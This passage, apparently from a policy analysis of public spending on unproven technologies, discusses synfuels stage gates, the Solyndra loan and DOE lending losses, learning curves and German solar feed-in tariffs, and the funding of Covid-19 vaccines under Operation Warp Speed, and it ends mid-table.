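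Synfuels are a weaker example of Cohen's argument than Clinch River is. The journal article *Why it is Difficult to Implement Industrial Policies* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same programme: shifting markets and rivalry between businesses make such a policy hard to establish. Cohen told Michaud that when the oil price dropped, politicians lost interest in alternative energy and funding collapsed. The National Academies also found that federal budgets for fossil energy research fell very quickly from 1982, after a change of administration and the first decline in oil prices. The government could evidently stop funding, but it did so mainly in response to elections and the oil market, and the research findings seem to have mattered less.

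### How far stage gates help

A common remedy is the stage gate, a scheduled review at which a programme receives its next round of funding only if it has met conditions fixed in advance. For synfuels, the conditions could have been the declining cutoffs from the calculation, with spending continuing past $5 billion only if the expected premium over oil was below $5.50, and past $7.5 billion only if it was below $2.75. A minister or congressional committee could still override the written cutoffs, but would have to do so openly.

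The number of gates also matters. When Weitzman and colleagues allowed the government only one review, after it had spent the whole subsidy, every cutoff fell to less than half its previous value, and two of the nine were no longer positive. They suspected that three or four reviews would be almost as good as continuous ones. Gates also limit the damage from stopping late, since a programme that wrongly passes one gate can still be stopped at the next.

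Gates work only if somebody controls the money between them. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Management of Demonstration Projects Would Be Limited* (1981) noted that the law barred the Corporation from any direct role in building or operating demonstration projects. It could take part in management decisions, but it had less control than the Department of Energy had over its own projects. Private sponsors were supposed to provide some of the missing discipline because their own money was at risk. Sponsors do sometimes stop, but the public may then have to pay. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1986) records that in August 1985 the sponsors of the Great Plains plant, which made gas from coal, withdrew and defaulted on a $1.54 billion federally guaranteed loan.

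If the government had to support synthetic fuels, Joskow and Pindyck preferred that it instead guarantee a price for broad categories of fuel and leave companies to choose the technology. A company whose plant does not work then has nothing to sell and receives nothing, so technical failure ends the spending without a political decision. But the government takes on the external risk, because it has to pay more for each barrel as oil gets cheaper, and falling oil prices were the problem in the 1980s.

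None of this removes the political reasons for continuing a project. The government had the relevant information about Clinch River by the mid-1970s, so it would have learned little from another review. Small first stages may do more to reduce political pressure, because they employ fewer people and have fewer defenders. But synfuels were poorly suited to small stages, since the most important information came from full-size plants that each needed $2 billion to $3 billion in subsidies. States were competing for coal demonstration grants as early as 1975, when Littlewood, in *The new factor in the energy situation*, described the grants as a new pork barrel. Cohen proposed separating science from technology development within the government, so that a large project with rising costs could no longer take money from the research funded alongside it, even if the project continued.

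Stricter gates can also end programmes that deserve to continue. Pindyck mentions work by MacKie-Mason showing that when managers know more about a project's costs than the investors who pay for it, projects are abandoned too often. In the pilot example, if the government drops a successful technology with probability p and builds a failed one with probability q, the plan is worth 50 − 60p − 80q. A government that drops one success in four and builds one failure in four gets 15 from the pilot. If a tougher gate means it builds only one failure in ten but drops half of the successes, the value falls to 12.

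## American energy research and the Solyndra loan: judging one failure or the whole programme

In the synfuels calculations, the case for a programme depended on whether its next stage was worth paying for. Public debate about failed technologies more often starts with a single loss, and in American energy policy the usual example is Solyndra, a California company that made cylindrical solar panels.

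In September 2009 the Department of Energy approved a guarantee for a $535 million loan to Solyndra to build a factory in Fremont, which meant the government would repay the lender if the company could not. Solyndra received over $500 million in the next two years. In September 2011 it stopped production, began laying off 1,100 people and filed for bankruptcy, and taxpayers lost more than $500 million. Fox News' *Watchdog* reports that lawmakers and other critics cited the collapse as an example of wasteful government spending.

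### What officials knew in 2009

In hindsight, the Solyndra loan was certainly a waste of money. Whether it was a poor use of money at the time depends on what officials knew or could have found out in 2009.

After a four-year investigation, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found in *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) that Solyndra had made inaccurate and misleading statements, both when it applied and while it was drawing the loan. The inspector general put most of the blame on the company's officials but called the department's checks "less than fully effective". Solyndra had provided information that would have cast doubt on its earlier claims if anyone had considered it more closely. Department employees also described tremendous pressure to process applications. A lawyer for Solyndra's former chief executive rejected the findings, insisting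 that the company had been truthful and blaming its failure on subsidised Chinese panels, according to KSL's *Solyndra misrepresented facts to get loan guarantee*.

Some officials had doubts before the decision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Department of Energy knew of Solyndra risks, former FBI agent finds* quotes a White House budget official who wrote on 10 March 2009, "This deal is NOT ready for prime time." Ten days later the department announced a conditional commitment to Solyndra, before the marketing and legal reviews were complete. Department officials replied that they had all the reviews by the time the financing closed in September.

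These findings are better evidence of a poor decision than the bankruptcy is, because a careful lender might also have lost the money when cheap panels arrived from China. The department overlooked contradictions in information it already had, and checking them would have cost very little compared with $535 million. Failing to check was probably wasteful even before the outcome was known, although nobody can be sure that a closer look would have led officials to refuse the guarantee.

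The four-year investigation cannot show whether Solyndra's application was handled unusually badly, because loans that are repaid don't receive similar investigations for comparison. *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee Program for Clean Energy Technologies*, the inspector general's audit of the whole programme, found that records did not always show how officials had dealt with risks before granting guarantees. Some of the loans that turned out well may therefore have had files just as weak.

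### Losses and interest across all the loans

According to the Department of Energy's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation*, its lending office had paid out $52.8 billion by 30 June 2026. Borrowers had repaid $17.8 billion of this and paid another $6.9 billion in interest. Actual and estimated losses came to $1.03 billion, or 2.0 per cent of the money paid out, about half of it from Solyndra. The department subtracts the losses from the interest and reports a $5.87 billion gain to the federal budget.

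This gain is not a profit, because the interest figure does not subtract what the Treasury paid to borrow the money. If borrowing cost more than 85 per cent of the interest received, the gain becomes a loss. The Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing FY 2027 Congressional Justification* reports nearly $5 billion in total interest from the main programme for innovative energy projects by September 2025. OpenOMB's *Title 17 Innovative Technology Direct Loan Financing Account* shows about $495 million set aside in a single budget authorisation for that programme's interest payments to the Treasury.

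The loss rate may also change, since borrowers still owe about $34 billion, and it depends on which loans one counts. The innovative energy programme had lost 3 per cent of the money it paid out, and the programme for vehicle manufacturers 1 per cent. The Department of Energy's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary* reports the same total losses of $1.03 billion for September 2025, but a rate of 2.1 per cent. The rate later fell to 2.0 per cent only because the office lent more. *Energy Dominance Financing Isn't Truly Dominant. But It Should Be* (Lane and Dellatolas, 2026) describes a package of nearly $27 billion for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, agreed in February 2026. Loans like this to established utilities may lower the loss rate further, but they would not show that earlier loans to unproven companies were wise.

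Lane and Dellatolas think a default rate of about 2 per cent compares well with private lending. They also complain that the office has become too cautious in choosing projects. Both may be true, in which case the low rate is partly a sign that the office is avoiding the risks it was set up to take.

Interest is a poor defence of risky lending because a lender earns only interest from even the most successful company, whereas an investor with shares in ten new companies can lose everything on nine and still profit from the tenth. If the government earns one percentage point more than it pays to borrow, it must hold $5 billion of sound loans for ten years to recover a $500 million loss. It can improve these terms by taking a share in the gains, as it did in 2025 when it obtained warrants (rights to buy shares) in a lithium venture that had received one of its loans. Otherwise, the case for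 risky loans rests mainly on benefits to other people, such as cheaper energy and cleaner air, which do not appear in the loan accounts.

### Counting the benefits of twenty-two years of research

The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) tried to count such benefits for research the department had funded since 1978. Congress wanted to know whether the department's energy efficiency and fossil fuel programmes, which had cost about $22.3 billion, had been worth the money. A committee studied 39 cases, covering most of the fossil fuel spending and about a fifth of the efficiency spending. It chose the cases by judgement, not at random, and included failures.

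The committee sorted benefits into three columns by how certain they were. Realised benefits come from a finished technology that market and policy conditions favour. Options benefits come from a finished technology that is not yet worth using but might become so if conditions change. All other benefits count as knowledge, including anything people learned from a technology that failed. A failed car engine, for example, could have only a knowledge benefit. Within each column, the committee separated economic, environmental and security benefits, so a new kind of window glass could have a realised economic benefit.

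This separation prevents a programme's defenders from adding possible future gains to savings already made. The table compares costs with realised economic benefits only, in billions of 1999 dollars. The last column gives the share of the estimated benefit that the department's research must have produced to cover its cost.

| Programme | Cost | Realised economic benefit | Share needed to cover the cost |
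|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1978–2000 | about 7 | about 30 | 23 per cent |
| Fossil fuels, 1978–1986 | 6.0 | 3.4 | Cannot cover it |
| Fossil fuels, 1986–2000 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 61 per cent |

The committee tried to count only benefits that would not have occurred without the department, but in most cases it found no reliable way to measure this. Even if three-quarters of the $30 billion in efficiency benefits would have come anyway, the rest would cover the cost of the whole efficiency programme, including projects the committee never examined. The fossil fuel result is much less secure because realised benefits over the full period exceeded costs by only about 3 per cent. A small overestimate of the department's role would mean that the fossil fuel programme actually made a net loss.

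Most of the efficiency gain came from three fairly modest projects in buildings: better refrigerators, electronic controls for fluorescent lights, and coated window glass that reduces heat loss. The committee valued the environmental benefits at $60 billion to $90 billion, and a single programme to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution produced much of that total. Anyone who had examined only the other efficiency projects could easily have concluded that the research was a waste. But the high average return is also a poor guide to what the next project will earn, because most projects earned far less.

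The weak early results for fossil fuels partly reflect the synfuels effort. Large plants for turning coal into liquid fuel and gas, built and run between 1978 and 1981, took more than a quarter of all the money spent on fossil fuel research over the 22 years. Some of the later gains came from cheaper research, which showed that stricter rules on waste and airborne toxic emissions were unnecessary. The committee counted the costs this avoided as a benefit. This is a clear example of the value of information, because the findings changed a decision.

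### What an unused option is worth

The committee placed improved methods for making liquid fuel from coal in the options column. American companies still do not use them on any significant scale. Whether the research was worth paying for depends on how likely those methods were to become useful and how much they would then have saved.

Suppose a finished technology would save the country $10 billion if oil became scarce in the next 20 years, and the chance of this is 10%. Ignoring discounting, the option to use the technology is worth $1 billion at the start. If oil stays plentiful, the option ends up worthless, but paying less than $1 billion for it was still reasonable, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down. After ten years with no sign of scarcity, the chance of scarcity in the remaining ten years and the value of the option have both roughly halved.

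A substitute for oil is worth much less if another technology could do nearly the same job. If a fuel would save $10 billion in a shortage that has a 10% chance of happening, its expected benefit is $1 billion. But if a second fuel would save $9 billion in the same shortage, having the first as well adds only 0.1 × $1 billion, or $100 million. A government that develops five similar substitutes and values each at $1 billion has counted almost the same benefit five times.

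Some options do become useful. The committee also listed research on gas from eastern shales in the options column, a few years before American shale gas production grew enormously, though that timing does not show how much of the growth the research caused. But a claimed options benefit with no probability and no end date can never be proved wrong, because its defenders can always say that conditions may yet change. The committee gave dollar totals for realised economic benefits but not for options, so readers cannot tell whether the options were worth what they cost.

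Knowledge benefits are even harder to use to defend a programme. The committee thought every technology the department funded had added some knowledge, so readers cannot use this column to tell a useful failure from a useless one. Defenders of a failed project should be able to name a later decision that its results changed or could have changed.

### Whether to continue after a poor result

After Solyndra and another American panel maker went bankrupt, some commentators argued that further public investment in solar technology was not worthwhile. In *Should We Give Up After Solyndra?*, Webster, Fisher-Vanden and colleagues (2015) studied a more general case, in which two clean technologies can replace each other and one is cheaper today. They examined how much research money should go to the more expensive one, and how that amount should change if the first results are poor.

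They begin with two stages and a fixed research budget. Let R₁ be research spending on the cheap technology and R₂ spending on the expensive one. Spending R lowers a technology's cost by f(R), with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. With probability p, research on the expensive technology goes unusually well, its cost reduction is k times as large, and it becomes the cheaper of the two. Society then uses it, and otherwise uses the first technology. The best division of the budget satisfies

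p × k × f′(R₂) = (1 − p) × f′(R₁)

where f′ is the cost reduction from one more dollar. The left side is the expected gain from giving that dollar to the expensive technology, and the right side is the expected gain from giving it to the cheap one.

The share of the budget an expensive technology should receive depends as much on the size of a rare success as on its probability. Suppose p, the chance of a lucky result, is 0.2 and cost reductions rise with the square root of spending. If a lucky result doubles the cost reduction, and this makes the expensive technology the cheaper option, that technology should receive a fifth of the budget. If a lucky result quadruples the reduction, the technology should receive half, even though four times out of five nobody will use it.

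Webster and colleagues then built a larger model of the world economy and climate, with seven stages at which a planner can change research spending. They based the relative costs of wind and solar on American estimates from 2015, when solar electricity cost about two-thirds more than wind. They used patent citations to estimate how widely research results vary. For solar, most results were below average and a few were far above it. If every result were average, the planner should spend about 20 per cent as much on solar research as on wind. Including the uncertainty raises the first-stage figure to nearly 50 per cent, or about a third of the combined budget.

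In 1,000 runs of the model, a solar result counted as poor if it was less than half the average. The first result was poor in 387 runs. The best response was to cut second-stage spending on solar research from $710 million to $634 million, a reduction of only 11 per cent. After three poor results in a row, the planner should spend almost nothing on solar research.

One poor result made success much less likely. The chance that solar would eventually supply more energy than it would with average results fell from 7.1 to 1.8 per cent. About 71 of the 1,000 runs ended in success, and about seven of those began with a poor result, so a planner who always gave up after a poor first result would lose roughly a tenth of the successes. The planner also continues after a poor result because solar will probably supply some energy even if it never overtakes wind, so making it cheaper is still useful.

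However, the model probably makes persistence look too attractive. Its planner already knows how often solar research produces good and bad results, so it never lowers its expectations after a poor result. A real government does not know these odds. Suppose it thinks the rate of poor results is either 39 per cent, as in the model, or 80 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. After one poor result, the probability that the higher rate is correct rises to about two-thirds, and after three it is about 90 per cent. Such a government should cut spending faster than the model implies.

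The model is also difficult to apply to Solyndra itself. The government was financing a factory, not a stage of research, and the company failed partly because other manufacturers had made solar panels cheaper. Each of the model's seven stages also seems to cover about 50 years, since the paper treats 35 ten-year decisions as a finer version of the same problem. Three poor stages are therefore not comparable to three bankrupt companies. Webster and colleagues also do not address how much research governments should fund and how much they should leave to companies. Their results support continuing solar research after one failure, but they do not show that the government should have guaranteed this loan or another like it.

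### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the result is no evidence of what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988) measured it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. They asked students to rate described decisions on a scale from 3, for a clearly correct decision, to −3, for an inexcusable one. In one case a doctor operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation should relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The man recovers in one version of the case and dies in another.

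The students understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had, so the result should not have affected their ratings. They still rated the doctor's decisions higher when they turned out well. The same happened with gambles for money. The students whom the researchers asked about this said they should not consider outcomes, but they did so anyway.

Outside an experiment, people judging a decision seldom have all the information, so a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad. That evidence is often weak, as with the failed pilot, but outcome bias leads people to treat it as much stronger than it is.

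The inspector general's staff knew that Solyndra had failed, which may have made the warning signs look more obvious than they were in 2009. The budget official wrote the email before anyone knew the outcome, so it avoids this problem, but it is only one email, and most large loans probably have at least one sceptic. A fairer test would give reviewers the files of repaid and failed loans with the results removed and ask which loans they would have approved. This would also reveal careless decisions that turned out well, which outcome bias tends to hide.

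### What to record before the results arrive

The National Research Council rightly warned that a research programme with no failures is too cautious, but the head of a badly run programme can use the same argument. Without forecasts made in advance, a defender can describe any failure as one that everyone should have expected.

A stated success rate makes the defence testable. Suppose managers announce at the start that one project in five should succeed, and define what will count as success. If the first ten projects all fail, the forecast could still be right, because ten straight failures would happen about 11 per cent of the time even if it were. If the first 20 fail, the forecast is probably wrong, because the chance of that would be only about 1 per cent if it were right. These figures assume that projects fail independently. Several fuel projects that all depend on a high oil price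 will tend to fail together, so it takes more of them to test the forecast.

The record should also include a judgement about what private companies would do without public money. Later work by the National Research Council (hosted by OurEnergyPolicy, 2012) included this judgement when evaluating research in advance, along with the chance of success and the value of succeeding. The answer differs between industries. The council's 2001 committee thought public money could achieve a lot in construction, a fragmented industry whose companies have weak incentives to innovate. This makes its large estimate for buildings more believable. Solyndra's defenders pointed to the company's veteran private investors. Their involvement was some evidence that the project was sound, but it was also a reason to ask how much public help the project needed.

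Managers should also write down their conditions for stopping, as with stage gates. The same committee recommended such milestones for development and demonstration projects. With a loan, the obvious time to check them is before each payment to the borrower, when the Department of Energy says it now reviews the borrower's finances. For Solyndra, one condition could have been to stop payments if the market price of panels fell too low for the company to repay its debt. Outsiders can check that price themselves, whereas a review that relies on the borrower's own account may miss the reason to stop. Solyndra was still giving the department misleading information while it drew the loan.

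When the federal government guarantees a loan, its budget must include an estimate of the expected lifetime cost to taxpayers, known as the credit subsidy. It would be fairer to compare losses with these estimates than with zero. But the estimates concern repayment, not how likely the technology was to work or whether a private lender would have financed it. In 2025 GAO warned that the lending office could not be sure it was choosing projects that served its programmes' goals unless it corrected its guidance for reviewing applications. Lane and Dellatolas add that the office has since reduced or ended some of its public reporting on applications and existing loans, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

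## Solar power subsidies: when early purchases lower later prices

German electricity customers had been paying for the fall in panel prices that helped to ruin Solyndra. In April 2000 Germany introduced a law that offered people who installed solar panels a fixed price, called a feed-in tariff, for the electricity they supplied to the grid. The price was typically guaranteed for 20 years and was far above the electricity's market value. One aim of the law was to bring costs down by creating a large market, so part of the benefit would go to people who bought panels later.

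### What Germany paid

Germany was paying close to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour for power from panels installed before 2009, while new panels needed only about 10, according to Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016). Wirth (2025) estimates in *Recent Facts about Photovoltaics in Germany* that by the end of 2020 the solar tariffs had cost about €100 billion more than the electricity sold for. The annual extra cost rose steeply until 2014 and then settled at €9 billion to €10 billion. Customers paid it through a levy on their bills until mid-2022, when the federal government took over. Many energy-intensive companies were largely exempt, so households paid more.

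Solar subsidies were easy to criticize in the early years. Electricity Forum's *Germany's renewable myth* noted that solar panels supplied only 0.6 per cent of German electricity in 2008, and estimated that the panels installed between 2000 and 2010 would cost a net $73 billion.

By 2024 solar panels supplied nearly 14 per cent of the electricity Germany used. Panel prices fell by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2020, according to Wirth. New large plants produce electricity for 4 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and small rooftop systems that start up by the end of 2025 receive a tariff of at most 7.86 cents.

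Wirth also cites a university study which found that the tariffs for all renewables cost German consumers €157 billion between 2011 and 2018, while solar and wind power saved them €227 billion, largely by lowering electricity prices. Much of this saving is probably a transfer from the owners of other power stations to their customers. Cost-benefit analysis counts such a transfer as zero, because one group loses what the other gains.

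### The experience curve

Learning by doing is the fall in a technology's unit cost as manufacturers produce more of it. Economists usually describe it with an experience curve:

c(x) = C₀ × x^(−b)

Here C₀ is the initial unit cost, x is cumulative output as a multiple of its initial level, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, b is about 0.32, and after ten doublings the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of C₀. Ten doublings increase cumulative output about a thousandfold, so the first few require much less spending than the last few.

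Costs fall at very different rates for different technologies. Newbery (2017), in *Evaluating RES support*, gives a fall of 20 to 22 per cent per doubling for solar panels over 40 years, 12 per cent for onshore wind and 1 to 5 per cent for capturing and storing carbon dioxide. After ten doublings at 12 per cent, the cost is 28 per cent of the original, and at 3 per cent it is 74 per cent.

The rate has an even larger effect on the subsidy needed. Suppose solar capacity costs 100 per gigawatt when the world has built one gigawatt, and equally useful capacity from another source costs 40. A government pays the difference until solar power is competitive.

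| Fall in cost per doubling | Cumulative output when solar power matches its rival | Total subsidy until then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 17 gigawatts | 220 |
| 15 per cent | 50 gigawatts | 520 |
| 10 per cent | 415 gigawatts | 2,900 |

Halving the learning rate from 20 to 10 per cent multiplies the subsidy required by 13. At 20 per cent, the subsidy looks like a good investment, because by the time cumulative output reaches 100 gigawatts, buyers have saved 980 compared with the rival, over four times the subsidy. But if cumulative output grows by a quarter each year, solar power takes about 13 years to match the rival's price and another eight to reach 100 gigawatts. Since the savings come after the subsidy, discounting reduces them much more.

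Each additional gigawatt also lowers the cost less as the total grows. At a constant learning rate, going from 100 gigawatts to 200 lowers the cost by the same percentage as going from one to two, but takes 100 gigawatts of purchases instead of one. This is one reason why a case for early subsidies does not support keeping them permanently. By August 2026 the German cabinet had agreed to phase out fixed tariffs for new solar systems, a decision Rausch (2026) broadly supports in *Die Einspeisevergütung hat ihre Aufgabe erfüllt*. He considers the tariffs central to solar power's early success, but thinks learning effects now matter much less for standard panels and that many households would install them without the tariffs.

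### Cost per tonne today and cost over time

In *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Gillingham and Stock (2018) collected estimates of what policies cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. They call these costs static because they cover one project over its life and ignore its effects on later projects. The estimates were $1 to $10 a tonne for reforestation, $2 to $260 for wind subsidies and $140 to $2,100 for solar subsidies. One study estimated that the German and Spanish solar tariffs cost €500 to €1,300 a tonne, or about $574 to $1,492. For comparison, the Obama administration estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide did about $46 of damage.

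An official who picks the cheapest policies from such a list will plant trees and reject the solar tariffs. If solar power avoids a tonne of emissions for $574, and avoiding that tonne is worth $46, the purchase loses $528. But if the purchase also reduces the cost of avoiding each of the next 1,000 tonnes by 53 cents, it breaks even, provided those later savings are not discounted. Gillingham and Stock call a cost that includes such effects a dynamic cost. They point out that many of the cheapest policies can avoid only a small amount of emissions, whereas the technologies that could replace most fossil fuels were among the most expensive on their list.

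The static result also depends on the estimate of damage. Wirth cites a German environment agency range of €195 to €680 a tonne. Even the lowest figure would roughly cover the cost of California's solar programme, $130 to $196 a tonne, without counting any benefit from learning. The German and Spanish tariffs would pass the static test only if their cost was near the bottom of its range and the damage near the top.

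Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, give a different reason to begin with costly measures. They explain in a summary for VoxEU that cutting emissions takes time and requires investment in long-lived assets, so it can be right to start with the most expensive and difficult work even if nobody expects the technology to improve. They find that it may be better to spend $25 to avoid a tonne of emissions in public transport or the power sector than $15 in a sector where equipment is cheaper or emissions can be cut less. For example, if a country wants to be free of emissions in 30 years and rebuilding its railways will take that long, it should start on them now, even if insulating houses would cut emissions more cheaply.

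This argument for starting early is stronger for electricity grids than for solar panels, which can be installed quickly. Germany added an average of 1.9 gigawatts of solar capacity a year from 2013 to 2018, and 16.9 gigawatts in 2024 alone. The case for paying 50 cents per kilowatt-hour for solar power therefore rests mainly on the learning that lowers later prices.

### Newbery's appraisal

Newbery (2018), in *Evaluating the case for supporting renewable electricity*, included learning in a full cost-benefit analysis of a worldwide solar programme starting in 2015. The programme pays to build more capacity each year, and the unit cost falls along an experience curve to a minimum. The benefits are mainly the fossil fuel that solar power replaces and the carbon dioxide emissions it avoids. He values the avoided carbon dioxide at $37.50 a tonne.

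He also needed a counterfactual, because without solar panels the world would have used other clean technologies. He assumed that after 20 years in most cases, these would do the same job at a similar cost. He counted no benefit from learning or avoided carbon after that, which lowers his estimate of solar power's benefits.

In the main case, benefits are 1.58 times costs at a 3 per cent discount rate. The ratio ranges from 1.18 to 1.75 across the eight solar cases, and from 0.94 to 1.18 for onshore wind, where costs fall more slowly and the world had already built so much capacity that each doubling was expensive. For every megawatt of solar capacity in place at the start, the net benefit falls from $7.3 million at a 3 per cent discount rate to $3.3 million at 5 per cent and $0.8 million at 8 per cent, where the programme barely breaks even.

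These results do not show that Germany's early tariffs were worthwhile, because the programme begins when a complete solar system costs $1,050 per kilowatt and everything spent before that is a sunk cost. But Newbery also estimates the value of each country's purchases in lowering later costs. This value was $822 for a kilowatt installed in 2010 and $472 for one installed in 2015. Germany's total is about $29 billion, less than a third of the €100 billion in extra costs its customers had paid by 2020.

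The two figures aren't exactly comparable. Newbery values all panels installed before 2010 at the 2010 rate, although earlier ones probably contributed more. The €100 billion includes payments for panels installed after 2015 but excludes payments still due on older contracts. The clean electricity is a further benefit, which may be large if the German damage estimates are right. On these figures, though, the gains from cheaper panels alone do not seem to cover the subsidies, even when counted worldwide.

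### Progress that would have come anyway

This assumes that purchases caused the price to fall. Nordhaus (2014) objects in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that experience curves cannot easily separate learning from technical progress that would have happened anyway. Because output grows over time, a cost that falls with one also appears to fall with the other.

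A little algebra shows how large the error can be. Let cumulative output grow at a rate g per year, and let costs fall at a rate h per year whether or not anybody buys. If β is the true effect of output, an analyst who fits an experience curve will find

b = β + h/g

With g at 25 per cent and b at 0.32, costs fall by about 8 per cent a year. If half of that decline would have happened anyway, β is 0.16, and the true learning rate is about 11 per cent per doubling instead of 20. In the earlier example, buyers pay a subsidy of 220 while the cost falls from 100 to 40. But the cost would have fallen to 63 without their purchases, so they are responsible for only 23 of the total reduction of 60.

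Progress of this kind is a reason to wait, as Pindyck's external uncertainty is, because the gain comes without anyone paying for it. If all progress came this way, a country that waited 11 years would get the panels for 40 and save the subsidy, but it would go without clean electricity in the meantime.

There is some evidence that early purchases helped lower prices. Gillingham and Stock note that panel sales began to grow around 2002, with German and Californian support, while the steepest fall in prices came after about 2007. If cheaper panels had caused the growth in sales, prices should have fallen first. They also cite Gerarden, who estimates that subsidies led manufacturers to innovate, which raised the subsidies' long-run benefits to other people by at least 22 per cent.

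The timing is not conclusive, because other things changed as well. Wirth attributes the rise of Asian manufacturers to industrial policy and cheap credit, which allowed them to build very large factories. They would have had less reason to build them without European customers, but that does not make European demand the only cause. For an earlier period, 1980 to 2001, Gillingham and Stock cite Nemet's estimate that larger factories accounted for 43 per cent of the fall in cost. Nemet attributes most of the rest to improvements in module efficiency, which he credits to research.

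Even when purchases lower costs, a subsidy may be unnecessary, because a company that keeps the gains from its own learning already has a reason to sell early at a loss. Gillingham and Stock think firms that install rooftop panels may keep these gains. The case for public money is stronger in panel manufacturing, where Newbery argues that intense competition makes the gains hard for companies to keep.

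Newbery takes Nordhaus's objection seriously but does not resolve it. He reports one study in which cumulative output had no statistically significant effect after controlling for time and research spending. In another study that included research spending, solar power's learning rate was 18 per cent instead of 22. At that rate, Newbery's ratios fall to 1.44 with fast growth and 1.18 with slower growth. He did not test a rate as low as 11 per cent for solar panels. Wind power, with rates of 7 and 12 per cent, came out close to break-even, so a true rate of 11 per cent for solar could well remove most of the estimated gain.

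### Paying for research instead of purchases

A government can also try to lower a technology's cost through research. *Rare breakthroughs vs. incremental development in R&D strategy* (Fertig, 2018) presents a real-options model in which a planner divides money between research and learning by doing, and can change the division as results arrive. Research has a small chance of producing a breakthrough, while purchases lower the cost slowly and fairly steadily.

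She finds that the planner should favour research when the technology is still very expensive or must be ready soon, when the budget is small, or when little progress will come from elsewhere. In each case steady cost reductions will not be enough, so the programme can succeed only through a breakthrough.

In the earlier example, making solar power competitive requires a subsidy of 220 when costs fall by 20 per cent per doubling. A government with only 100 to spend would run out of money with the cost at 66, still well above the rival's 40. Unless somebody else continued the purchases, it would do better to spend the 100 on research with even a modest chance of reducing the cost below 40. Germany could keep buying for two decades, so purchases were a more reasonable choice there than in a country with a small programme.

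### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Solar panels are an unusually favourable case, and people remember them because they succeeded. Gillingham and Stock give the counterexample of nuclear power, whose cost rose even though American governments heavily subsidised research on it. Speakers at a National Academies workshop described similar increases for French reactors and for the Lockheed TriStar, an airliner. Some costs stay roughly the same because the work is already well understood, such as the cost of digging up roads to seal leaking gas pipes.

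Suppose a government does not know whether a new technology's cost will fall by 20 per cent per doubling or not at all. If it commits to buying 16 more gigawatts whatever happens, it loses about 970 if the cost doesn't fall. If the cost does fall, the net gain by 100 gigawatts is about 760. The commitment is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of the cost falling is above 56 per cent. If the government instead buys one gigawatt and stops if the price has not fallen, it risks only 60, and the purchase is worthwhile if that chance is just over 7 per cent. In practice, one doubling would seldom be enough to tell whether the cost will fall, but testing over the first few would still cost little.

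German officials could use this option only in part. They repeatedly lowered the tariff for new systems, which is now 85 to 90 per cent below its 2000 level. But they had promised owners of existing systems their original tariff for 20 years, so the high payments for early panels continued long after panel prices had fallen. For the same reason, Rausch does not expect the planned phase-out to save billions quickly.

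Those long contracts were also a costly way to persuade people to buy. Researchers at Rausch's institute found that homeowners valued a euro of future solar income at only about 67 cents. Equivalent grants at the time of purchase would have saved more than a third of public spending between 2012 and 2021. This part of the spending is easier to criticise than the early purchases as a whole, since grants would have led to a similar number of panels for less money. Whether the tariffs were wasteful when officials set them depends on how much those officials could have known about homeowners' preferences.

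### Who paid and who gained

German feed-in tariffs subsidized imported panels on the same terms as German-made ones, and lower panel prices benefited buyers everywhere. Newbery compares each country's share of the learning benefits from panels installed by 2015 with its share of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1950.

| Country | Share of learning benefits | Share of emissions, 1950–2013 |
|---|---|---|
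| Germany | 21 per cent | 5 per cent |
| China | 18 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Japan | 14 per cent | 5 per cent |
| United States | 11 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Italy | 10 per cent | 2 per cent |

The same programme can therefore pass or fail an appraisal depending on whose benefits are included. Suppose subsidies cost a country 100 and give its residents 40 in benefits from cleaner electricity. The subsidies also make future panels cheaper, which is worth 120 worldwide, but the country will buy only 5 per cent of those panels, so its residents gain 6 of that. If the appraisal includes everyone, the benefits total 160 and the programme passes. Under the Green Book's normal rule of counting only a country's own residents, the benefits total 46 and the programme fails.

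Each country also has a reason to let others pay for the early panels. If every country does this, nobody buys them and the price stays high. Newbery suggests a common fund, with contributions based partly on past emissions. The fund would hold annual auctions and support the developers who asked for the least subsidy, preferably in sunny places. If contributions were based only on past emissions, the United States would have paid a quarter of the total.

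The tariffs cost Germany about €10 billion a year, compared with a foreign aid budget of €12.5 billion in 2014. German politicians did not present them as a way to help other countries, and supporters expected them to build up a German industry. In 2007 a German company was the world's largest producer, but by 2023 China had more than 80 per cent of manufacturing capacity at every stage of production. If Germany had limited the tariffs to German panels, it might have kept more of its factories, but it would have paid more for each panel and probably done less to lower the price for everyone else.

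## Covid-19 vaccines: paying for several candidates before any was proven

In 2020 governments paid for Covid-19 vaccines without knowing whether any would work. German electricity customers, by contrast, had paid for solar panels that already worked, hoping later ones would cost less. Developing a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer, according to HSToday, and companies normally wait for trial results before building large factories. To save time, the United States and other buyers paid for several vaccines at once and funded factories while the trials were still running.

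### Six companies and $20 billion

The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, was a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that backed six companies. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that officials chose candidates that used different platforms, or technologies for provoking an immune response. By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion. The figures in the table come from GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

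| Company | Committed, $ billion | Payments before authorisation? | Position in the United States, 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 6.0 | No | Authorised in December |
| Moderna | 5.3 | Yes | Authorised in December |
| Sanofi | 2.2 | Yes | Final trials not yet started |
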